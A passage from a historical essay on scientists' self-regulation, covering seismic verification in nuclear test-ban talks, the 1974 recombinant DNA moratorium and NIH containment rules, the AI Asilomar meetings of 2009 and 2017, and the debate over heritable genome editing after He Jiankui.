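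Soviet diplomats refused for months to discuss the Hardtack data. When the scientists finally met again in November and December 1959, they disagreed about almost everything, as Barth describes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. One dispute was about how strong a signal a given explosion produces. Seismologists measure signals by magnitude, a logarithmic scale on which one unit means waves ten times larger. With M for magnitude and Y for the yield in kilotons, each delegation fitted a line to the test data:

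- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The two lines meet at about 45 kilotons, so the delegations nearly agreed about large explosions. At one kiloton, the American magnitude was 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. This difference had a large effect on estimates of how many earthquakes were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000 a year. The American scientists now put the number at 25,000, while the Soviet scientists put it first at 7,400 and then at 3,000.

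The lines differed partly because the Soviet scientists left out readings they considered unreliable. These included all those taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the structure of the earth's mantle weakens the waves. The Americans kept these readings. The statistician John Tukey said that other statisticians would look "in a very peculiar way" at anyone who followed the Soviet procedure.

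Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. But the American scientists had no instructions to disagree, and nothing in the records suggests that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. Hans Bethe strongly supported a test ban, yet he presented the cavity theory alongside Latter, who opposed one. The delegations probably differed about which mistake would be worse. The Americans feared missing a secret test and Fedorov feared losing a treaty, so each side resolved doubtful points in the way that seemed safer to it.

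In this case the Soviet scientists were closer to the truth. Richards and Zavales report that the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that observers might confuse with a five-kiloton explosion turned out to be roughly zero a year, not 100 to 500. But the Soviet scientists were partly lucky, because first motion, the method both sides relied on, proved very unreliable. Seismologists eventually learned to distinguish earthquakes from explosions by comparing P-waves with the slower waves that spread along the earth's surface. In June 1963 James Brune and two colleagues reported that most earthquakes they studied produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from explosions of similar strength. Nobody had developed this into a routine test by the time the negotiations ended that summer.

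### Inspections and the treaty of 1963

From 1960 the negotiators argued mainly about how many inspections to allow each year. The United States first wanted about twenty in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union offered three. American research then brought the two positions closer. Better records showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not 100, and seismometers in deep boreholes picked up much clearer signals. By the winter of 1962–63 Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections and Khrushchev was offering two or three.

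Three American and three Soviet scientists at the 1962 Pugwash conference in London suggested sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", which would not need foreign staff. Both governments took up the idea. The Americans thought seven stations on Soviet territory might be enough, but the Soviet Union would accept only three, and talks on the matter ended in January 1963.

In July Khrushchev offered to ban tests everywhere except underground. The negotiators finished within two weeks, and the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It has no provisions for verification, because each country could detect tests in the air, the sea and space by its own means. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the United States keep up an extensive programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades six countries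 carried out more than 1,500 such tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

Better seismology might have helped Kennedy in 1963, but it probably would not have won him a complete ban. With fewer unexplained tremors, he could have asked for fewer inspections. But opponents could still have argued that a test could be hidden in an underground cavity, and Kennedy lacked the Senate votes for a treaty with as few inspections as the Soviet Union might have accepted. The Soviet government regarded any inspection as an opportunity for espionage.

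Verification experts make claims that tests can quickly refute, a problem the Cambridge arms controllers did not face. A few explosions in Nevada discredited the Geneva experts' numerical estimate within months, but no single experiment could refute Schelling's theory about which weapons governments should prefer. The Geneva experts also could not say how much certainty was enough. A seismologist can estimate how many suspicious events a network will leave unexplained each year, but a government has to decide how many it can accept.

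### Velikhov's committee and an American environmental group

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified it by the 1980s, when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking it. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had been in power for a few months, stopped Soviet testing and asked the United States to join him. Reagan refused, and one reason he gave was that nobody could verify a ban.

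Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who had warned the Doty group about recordings, was by then vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He had also founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists Against the Nuclear Threat, with Roald Sagdeev, director of the Space Research Institute, as his deputy. The committee's leaders met members of the Federation of American Scientists in Moscow and Tbilisi in November 1983, when the two governments were hardly discussing nuclear weapons. Frank von Hippel, the federation's chairman, recalled in Peace Magazine that the federation had only about 5,000 members. He suspected that his hosts let people in Moscow believe it represented all American scientists.

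Participants disagree about who first thought of sending private citizens to monitor the test sites. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, says he got the idea from a paper on how to muffle underground explosions and proposed it to some of Velikhov's colleagues at a conference in Virginia. Von Hippel remembers Velikhov describing a similar plan to him on a bus in Copenhagen in October 1985. Velikhov may have heard of Cochran's proposal or thought of the plan himself. He and von Hippel arranged a workshop in Moscow, and on 28 May 1986 the Academy and the NRDC agreed to set up three stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million.

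The American team took twenty tons of equipment to Kazakhstan and began setting up the first station, near the Semipalatinsk test site, on 9 July. The Communist Party's Central Committee formally approved the project the same day. In its resolution, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), the Committee put Velikhov in charge and told the propaganda department to arrange a *Pravda* interview with him and a television report from one of the stations. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that the military strongly opposed the visit. To satisfy the military, Velikhov and Cochran agreed to switch the monitors off if Soviet testing resumed.

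The American government was less welcoming and would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an instrument that measures an explosion from close by. The Soviet scientists declined, so in November 1986 they had to choose the sites using information from their American colleagues. The Nevada stations began work in 1988.

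### What the stations measured

There were no nuclear explosions at Semipalatinsk during the moratorium, so the scientists tested their instruments on background noise, blasts from mines and quarries, and their own chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons. Two minutes before one scheduled explosion in Kazakhstan, the recorder started to move, and several people thought the charge had gone off early. A seismologist from San Diego immediately recognized the signal as a distant earthquake, and the explosion followed on time.

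The most detailed account of the results is a Russian history, Amramina and Pilipenko's *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (2018). It reports that three stations 200 to 300 kilometres from a test site could detect explosions of about 0.01 kilotons, and that Soviet seismologists could locate explosions to within three to five kilometres. In 1958 the experts had hoped to identify explosions 500 times larger, but with stations much farther away.

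The measurements also helped explain the alleged breaches of the 150-kiloton limit. The rock around Semipalatinsk absorbs less energy than the rock in Nevada, so the same explosion produces stronger seismic waves there. Richards and Zavales quote formulas for the two sites that give a magnitude of about 6.1 for a 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that signal would estimate the yield at about 470 kilotons. Amramina and Pilipenko say that calibration with nuclear explosions later showed that the Soviet Union had never exceeded the limit at Semipalatinsk.

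Specialists already knew much of this. Some American seismologists had published the argument about the rock, but Soviet censors cut every article about the alleged breaches out of Western journals, even those that cleared the Soviet Union. Amramina and Pilipenko concede that the project mostly refined what experts believed, and think its main achievement was showing politicians what seismology could do. Cochran similarly said that politicians often do not read technical papers, and those who do already have their own opinions, but a demonstration can get on the front page of the *New York Times*.

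On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. It was the first time the House had passed a binding moratorium. The NRDC attributed the vote to moderates who saw the stations as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. The House dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate that October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland.

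### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that scientists and doctors working across borders changed Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. He explained their success by the structure of the Soviet state. Power was so concentrated that outsiders rarely got a hearing, but if they persuaded the general secretary, he could quickly turn their proposal into policy and few people could stop him. When Gorbachev's reforms later dispersed power, his opponents could resist more easily, and the scientists became less effective.

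The chief objection is that Gorbachev was already willing. He announced the moratorium nine months before the NRDC signed its agreement. Velikhov had advised Gorbachev's predecessors, Andropov and Chernenko, and his committee was meeting Americans in 1983. But no foreign seismometers went to Semipalatinsk until Gorbachev was in charge, which suggests the leader mattered more than the network. The scientists also failed to save the moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 after the United States refused to stop.

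Economic decline gave Gorbachev a good reason to want arms control in general, but it explains the stations less well. The Soviet economy was stagnating, the military took a large share of it, and any leader would have needed a cheaper competition with the United States. The government could have stopped testing, however, without letting Americans into a closed military region. A defender of the economic explanation could reply that Gorbachev needed the United States to stop as well, and so had to answer its objection about verification. But he left that objection largely unanswered for most of a year, until the scientists offered him a way to deal with it, and Velikhov had to overcome the military's resistance before the plan could go ahead.

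Velikhov's influence had limits. In February 1987 he asked the Central Committee to let Americans see a laser test site that the Pentagon had described as a threat to satellites. Its staff objected that visitors would notice how old the equipment was, and the committee refused. That September he won permission to take members of Congress to a radar station near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. He did not get Americans into the laser site until 1989. He needed approval from Gorbachev and the party leadership, as Evangelista's theory predicts, but he kept proposing things that the military bureaucracy would not have suggested.

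The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Evangelista's. The scientists probably persuaded the Soviet government to admit foreign monitors sooner than it otherwise would have, but they did not persuade it to stop testing. Soviet negotiators had accepted control posts in principle as early as 1958, but the project put foreign instruments beside a Soviet test site for the first time.

The project's contribution to the rules that followed is harder to judge. In 1988 the two governments measured nuclear explosions at each other's sites using CORRTEX, the method Reagan preferred. A protocol of June 1990 allowed on-site inspections and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country, and the United States finally ratified the 1974 treaty. Amramina and Pilipenko see this as a result of the scientists' cooperation, but Pilipenko worked on related research himself, and American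 demands did at least as much to bring about the inspections.

The seismologists of 1986 installed working instruments, which gave governments stronger evidence than the estimate the Geneva experts had asked them to trust. James Brune, whose work on surface waves had come too late for the negotiators of 1963, helped lead the American team. But better verification removes only one objection to a limit, and a government that wants to keep testing can raise others. The Reagan administration also argued that it needed tests to develop its weapons, and the United States continued testing until 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts had recommended in 1958. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and opponents again argued that nobody could verify it.

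## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference, 1973–1976

Molecular biologists in the 1970s did the dangerous work themselves, so they could stop it without a treaty, whereas nuclear scientists could only advise the governments that owned the weapons. In July 1974, eleven molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments. Discussions followed, and two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued detailed rules based on them.

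The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different sources. Researchers typically used an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA separate from the bacterial chromosome, and inserted DNA from another organism. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copied the foreign DNA whenever it divided. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*. Many strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

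### Berg's committee and its letter

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first alarm about recombinant DNA to an experiment planned by Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. The laboratory was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals, and other biologists worried about what would happen if its genes got into gut bacteria. Berg gave up the experiment, and the concern led to a first, smaller meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California in 1973. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, then worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone toad genes in *E. coli*. Their success suggested that researchers could move almost any gene into a bacterium.

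In the summer of 1973, scientists at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids discussed the new methods and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a study committee. They published their request in *Science*. The Academy turned to Berg, who met at MIT in April 1974 with seven scientists from the first Asilomar conference, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They had reason to hurry because, as Time's *Doomsday* reports, researchers were asking for plasmids to do the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had abandoned two years earlier.

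On 26 July 1974, the committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), a letter asking scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already have, including new combinations of resistance. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee asked researchers only to think carefully before cloning other animal DNA. It also wanted NIH to form an advisory committee and scientists from around the world to meet early the next year.

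Berg and colleagues admitted that they had few experimental data about the possible danger and that some worthwhile research would be lost to the delay. But they described the experiments precisely enough for a biologist to know whether a project was covered. They also said the deferral should last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter even though it restricted their own field.

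The National Library of Medicine states that scientists observed the moratorium universally, although many protested. This is plausible, since complying required fairly little sacrifice. The moratorium covered only some of the work, few laboratories had mastered the technique, and the international meeting was seven months away. A researcher who broke the moratorium would also have had difficulty publishing the result. But nobody inspected laboratories, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have had good reason to keep quiet.

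### Matching containment to risk

The international meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), 150 people attended, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Much smaller groups had prepared the meeting. Berg, David Baltimore and Richard Roblin, who had signed the 1974 letter, wrote the conference's final statement with Sydney Brenner and Maxine Singer. David Hogness, who had also signed the letter, later led the subcommittee that drafted NIH's first version of the rules. A few people therefore worked on the problem from the first warning to the regulations, and the large conference gave them criticism and wider support.

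The participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended that researchers plan containment as part of every experiment and match its effectiveness as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Precautions would be strictest at first and change as knowledge improved.

Physical containment meant keeping organisms inside the laboratory with equipment and procedures, many of them already used by microbiologists for dangerous germs. Biological containment, a newer idea, meant using bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could hardly survive or spread outside the laboratory. Biological containment made agreement easier because it turned part of the argument over whether to do an experiment into a technical problem that the biologists knew how to work on.

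The Asilomar Summary Statement acknowledged that little was known about how escaped laboratory bacteria would survive, and less about whether foreign DNA would help them. Answering these questions required specialists in infection and microbial ecology. The participants therefore had to rank the dangers largely by judgement, and they recommended deferring the experiments they considered most dangerous: cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

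NIH's advisory committee met immediately after the conference and adopted the conference's recommendations as temporary rules. That July, the committee drafted its own guidelines at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and received many critical letters, most of them objecting that the draft was too lax. The committee then compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. After a public meeting in February 1976, the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the final guidelines on 23 June. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH (1976) pointed out in its announcement.

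Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains how the system worked. NIH defined four levels of physical containment:

- P1 was an ordinary laboratory with good microbiological practice.
- P2 added limits on access, and safety cabinets for work likely to release droplets into the air.
- P3 required a separate laboratory in which air flowed inwards, with all open vessels in cabinets.
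- P4 was a sealed facility of the kind used for the most dangerous germs, where researchers worked through gloves attached to airtight cabinets.

Experiments in *E. coli* also had three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant using K-12, a standard laboratory strain that does not normally settle in the human gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or the plasmid until no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign genes outside the laboratory. EK3 systems had to meet the same standard and pass tests in animals or people.

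The required combination depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. NIH assumed that DNA from organisms more closely related to humans was riskier because it was more likely to contain undetected human viruses. The table gives the basic requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cloned unsorted fragments of an organism's DNA.

| Source of the DNA | Containment required in 1976 |
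|---|---|
| Monkeys and other primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Fish, frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants without known pathogens or dangerous products | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Suppose a biologist wanted to find a particular monkey gene by cutting up all the DNA from a monkey's liver and cloning the pieces. Ordinary monkey DNA was not on the list of prohibited experiments, so the work could go ahead under either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Singer notes that by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so in practice the biologist needed a P4 facility, which few institutions had.

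The biologist could work under less strict rules by using DNA from embryonic monkey tissue, which was less likely to have picked up viruses and so required only P3 and EK2. The rules relaxed further once the contents of the DNA fragments were known. After isolating the gene and showing that the cloned DNA contained nothing harmful, the biologist could continue working on it at P2 with EK1.

The numbers also explain why NIH wanted two kinds of barrier. A millilitre of dense culture may contain a billion bacteria. Even if the bacteria met the EK2 standard, up to ten of them might keep the foreign genes alive after a spill, or up to 100,000 if someone spilled ten litres. NIH expected most such survivors to die out, because useless foreign genes would slow their growth. In NIH's example, an altered organism starts as 90 per cent of a population but grows 10 per cent more slowly than its natural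 competitor. After 207 generations, or less than nine days at one generation an hour, it is down to one in a million. Genes for antibiotic resistance, which the Berg committee had singled out with good reason, were an important exception because they could help bacteria survive wherever people used the drugs.

### Enforcement and relaxation

NIH could enforce its rules by ending the grant of anyone who disobeyed. Each university had to set up a committee to oversee the experiments, and the scientists who reviewed grant applications for NIH also had to check the proposed containment. The agency sent the guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. Fredrickson also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their precautions, which would make violations easier to notice.

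At first the rules bound only researchers with NIH support. Other federal agencies later required their own grantees to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), but the rules still did not cover private companies. Talbot, an NIH official, recounts in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that members of Congress introduced sixteen bills in 1977 and that none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. From January 1980 companies could register their experiments with NIH voluntarily. Talbot writes that many did, but they had no federal grants to lose if they broke the rules.

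NIH soon began to relax its guidelines. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted those it considered safest. Afterwards it revised the guidelines about every three months. By 1983 researchers had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated a hazard.

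This record could mean that the precautions worked or that they had been unnecessary. The second explanation is stronger for ordinary experiments in K-12, because no harm appeared after NIH relaxed the rules. That does not make the original caution foolish, since nobody had this evidence in 1974 and the pause was partly meant to gain time to collect it. But NIH was slow to collect it systematically. It published its formal plan for assessing the risks only in September 1979, nine months after the first major relaxation, so the decision to relax the rules depended heavily on expert judgement.

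### What the scientists left out

The Asilomar organisers treated recombinant DNA as a problem of laboratory safety. Critics thought the problem was much larger, and asked whether people should redesign living things at all, who would own the results, and whether governments would use the method to make weapons. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, quotes a 1975 *New York Times* article that connected the research with altering people to prevent disease "or to create armies of obedient slaves".

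NIH acknowledged that the guidelines and the discussions behind them had concentrated on safety. It accepted that altering human heredity would raise serious ethical and social problems, but left them for later public discussion. Berg later defended the narrow agenda, saying that Asilomar had too little time for the wider questions and that safety was the urgent one. This is a fair defence of a meeting that had to decide whether to end a moratorium, but a weaker one of the scientists' conduct in the following years, when they could have helped organise a broader discussion and mostly did not.

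For weapons, the scientists relied on the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning biological weapons that came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. Baltimore asked the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency whether the treaty covered weapons made with recombinant DNA, and its general counsel answered in July that it did. But the treaty had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme and later used genetic engineering in it. Asilomar could hardly have prevented this, since the participants had no influence over Soviet military laboratories. Still, the containment rules dealt only with accidents, not with the people most likely to make a dangerous organism on purpose.

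Another criticism concerned who took part. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. NIH's advisory committee originally had fourteen members, all scientists, many of them from fields that used the new methods. Researchers in those fields had an interest in being allowed to work, and some soon had a financial interest too. Boyer, who had signed the Berg letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before NIH issued guidelines that did not apply to companies.

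Self-interest does not explain everything the scientists did. They published their concerns instead of keeping them within the profession, invited reporters to Asilomar, and accepted rules that made many experiments slower and more expensive. NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA asked for members from outside science, and in 1976 a professor of government and a bioethicist joined. In 1978 NIH enlarged the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment or similar subjects. Local biosafety committees had to include two people from outside the institution. By then, however, the scientists had settled the basic approach of matching precautions to estimated risk.

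The public had its most direct say in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory, but some of its own biologists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, opposed it. Mayor Alfred Vellucci sided with them, and the City Council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued the guidelines. The council called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board studied the question. The board's members, who included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer, and a former mayor who sold heating oil, had known nothing about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed the next month.

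This result could reassure scientists who had feared public interference. It also supported the critics, since people without scientific training had understood the subject well enough to judge it and had added safeguards of their own. The board did not produce a different framework, but it was choosing among options the experts had prepared. If citizens had been involved in 1974, they might have asked about weapons or ownership as well as laboratory containment.

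Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation around Boston helped the commercial biotechnology industry operate there, and the area now has the world's densest cluster of such companies. This weakens the common assumption that restraint must slow a technology down, and gives some support to those who suspected that the rules were meant to let the work continue.

Other historians writing for the fiftieth anniversary have questioned the focus on a few Americans at one conference. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as key to producing guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. Britain's own official working party reported a month before Asilomar. Unlike the atomic scientists of 1946, the biologists therefore had colleagues abroad who could explain the proposals to their own governments.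 The editorial *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) pairs the conference, as a restriction organised by individual scientists, with the Biological Weapons Convention, as one organised by states.

Biologists have since tried similar methods for heritable genome editing and mirror life. Berg doubted that the model would work everywhere. In 2008 he advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because he thought it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

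### AI researchers at Asilomar, 2009 and 2017

In February 2009, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) met at Asilomar to discuss the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz, the association's president and a researcher at Microsoft, organised the panel and deliberately chose the site of the 1975 conference. The members considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, as well as nearer problems such as crime, privacy and legal responsibility. Most were sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would rapidly design better and better machines. In their interim report, they recommended more research, including on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. They did not ask anyone to postpone work, and the report was not binding.

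The panel had no equivalent of the tumour virus experiment. Berg's committee could name the plasmids and viruses that worried it, but AI researchers did not agree on what the dangerous system would be or whether anyone could build it, which would have made a useful moratorium hard to write. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, recalls similar confusion at philosophy conferences in 2009 and 2010. Speakers used "singularity" for a radical break caused by superhuman intelligence, but their accounts differed on its causes, timing, and even whether the new intelligence would belong to machines or enhanced humans.

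The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought a larger group to Asilomar in January 2017. Researchers, company leaders, economists, lawyers and philosophers discussed proposed principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. Thousands of people later signed them, including Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind.

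The Asilomar AI Principles called for more restraint than the 2009 report had. They said developers should cooperate so that competition did not lead them to neglect safety, and countries should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons. They also called for strict safety and control measures for systems that could improve or copy themselves in a way that might rapidly increase their abilities or numbers. But the participants did not define which systems these were or what measures would be strict enough, so a developer could sign and believe that its existing practice complied. The high threshold for agreement probably encouraged such general wording, since a specific limit would have given somebody a reason to object.

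These principles were not binding either. California's legislature endorsed them in a 2018 resolution, which created no legal duties. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares the Future of Life Institute's 2017 and 2023 calls for a moratorium on some AI research with the earlier calls to suspend genetic experiments. The comparison fits the institute's 2023 open letter, whose signatories asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but not the 2017 Asilomar principles, which did not call for a pause.

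Vermeer also suggests that rules like those for genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but could pose great risks. The biologists' rules were easiest to enforce where the government paid for the research. By 2017, companies were already paying for much of the leading AI work, which no public agency could stop by withdrawing a grant.

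## Biologists' efforts to stop heritable genome editing and mirror life

In January 2015 Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped to organise the Asilomar conference of 1975, joined another small meeting about a new way of altering genes, this time to discuss whether anyone should use it to change babies. A Chinese scientist did so less than four years later, against the advice of the main scientific bodies. Another group of biologists has since tried to stop anyone from building a bacterium out of mirror-image molecules. Both groups published a paper in *Science* and went on to larger conferences. But the first group was trying to restrain a cheap technique that laboratories already had, while the second probably started at least a decade before anyone could build a mirror-image bacterium.

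### From Napa to the summit of 2015

Genome editing means changing an organism's DNA at a chosen place. The CRISPR-Cas9 method, which Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues described in 2012, uses a short piece of RNA to guide an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. The cell often alters the sequence while repairing the cut. A patient's children don't inherit edits made to the patient's blood cells, but a child who develops from an edited embryo may carry the change in its own eggs or sperm and pass it on. Biologists call this heritable or germline editing.

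Researchers had already used CRISPR on mouse and monkey embryos when Doudna and a small group met in Napa, California, on 24 January 2015. The Innovative Genomics Institute's *IGI bioethics forum addresses concerns about CRISPR research* lists eighteen authors for the paper that followed in *Science* in March, including Berg, Baltimore, the geneticist George Church and the lawyers Henry Greely and Alta Charo. The meeting's participants all came from the United States. Several of the paper's authors, including Doudna and Church, had founded or advised companies developing uses of CRISPR.

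They asked scientists to strongly discourage any attempt to make edited babies while society discussed the question, even in countries whose laws might allow it. They also wanted open research on the risks and an international meeting. It was not entirely clear how firm this request was. The Innovative Genomics Institute said it wanted a halt until the larger meeting, not an outright ban. A later review, *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing*, describes the same paper as a call for a temporary moratorium like the one on recombinant DNA.

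*Moral reasons to edit the human genome* lists the International Society for Stem Cell Research as calling for a moratorium on clinical use of heritable genome editing. NIH called altering the germline in embryos "a line that should not be crossed" and refused to fund gene editing in embryos. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee also recommended a moratorium and, according to UN News (2015), warned that changes passed to descendants could "renew eugenics".

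The larger meeting took place in Washington that December. Its hosts included the American, British and Chinese academies of science, and Baltimore chaired it. The organisers concluded that heritable editing would be "irresponsible" until scientists knew more about its safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus", as *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* recounts. Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes* pointed out that they had called for neither a ban nor a moratorium.

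The organisers did not say who would decide when the evidence was good enough, or how anyone would recognise a consensus. In 2017 a report from the US National Academies moved a little further towards permission. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, it suggested that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for certain serious diseases, and again proposed no moratorium. The German Ethics Council noted that expert opinion had gone from forbidding the practice as long as the risks were unknown to permitting it once the risks had been determined.

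### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018, shortly before the second international summit on human genome editing opened in Hong Kong, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the girls gained very little for the risk. The data he presented at the summit suggested that his edits did not match the natural variant that protects some people from HIV, and that not all the cells in an embryo carried the same change.

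He Jiankui could claim that he met the academies' conditions, since HIV was a serious disease and he had looked for unintended edits. No committee had the job of checking this before he acted. Chinese government guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting edited embryos, but breaking them was not a crime. Several American scientists knew or suspected what he was planning, and some advised him against it, but none spoke out publicly. Baltimore told the Hong Kong summit that the scientific community had failed to regulate itself.

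A firmer rule might not have stopped He Jiankui. Investigators in Guangdong province reported in January 2019 that he had forged an ethics approval, and a man prepared to do that might also have ignored a moratorium. A plain prohibition would probably have had more effect on the embryologists and foreign advisers around him, who would have known that the project was forbidden without having to judge whether the benefits justified it.

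He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Implanting an edited human embryo has been a crime in China since March 2021. The summit's organisers called his experiment irresponsible, but in the same statement they said it was time to define a responsible pathway towards clinical trials. Critics thought it was an odd time to discuss how to permit the practice.

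### The proposed moratorium and its opponents

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, Charpentier and Feng Zhang, another CRISPR pioneer, proposed a global moratorium in the journal *Nature*. Each government would promise not to allow heritable editing in the clinic for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan with other countries for about two years, judged the use justified and had broad agreement among its people. Laboratory research on embryos could continue. The proposal filled part of the gap by having governments decide which uses to allow, though they would have joined voluntarily.

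Opponents said nobody could enforce a moratorium on a determined individual, that many countries already had laws against the practice, and that a temporary halt might be hard to lift even if the technique became safe. Doudna did not sign, and later that year she wrote that moratoria were no longer strong enough and the field needed regulation. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee, which in 2019 advised that clinical use would be "irresponsible at this time". In *WHO Asserts Leadership on Human Genome Editing*, the Center for Genetics and Society asked why, in that case, the committee did not endorse a moratorium.

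Concern about enforcement is a weak reason to reject the proposal, because governments that made the promise could have written it into criminal law, as China did. National laws have done much to restrict heritable genome editing. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues found that about 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and that none expressly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has since 2015 used the Food and Drug Administration's budget to stop the agency from considering trials of heritable editing.

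Commercial interest has still grown. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe, and another company, Manhattan Genomics, had similar plans. Companies that edit the cells of living patients tend to oppose embryo editing, since a scandal over babies could damage their business. In 2015 Edward Lanphier, chairman of their trade association, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, warned against germline editing. In 2025 the Alliance and two scientific societies asked for a ten-year international moratorium on it. Three children had been born from He Jiankui's work, but by the end of 2025 nobody else had publicly claimed to have produced a baby from an edited embryo.

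### Why a mirror bacterium might spread

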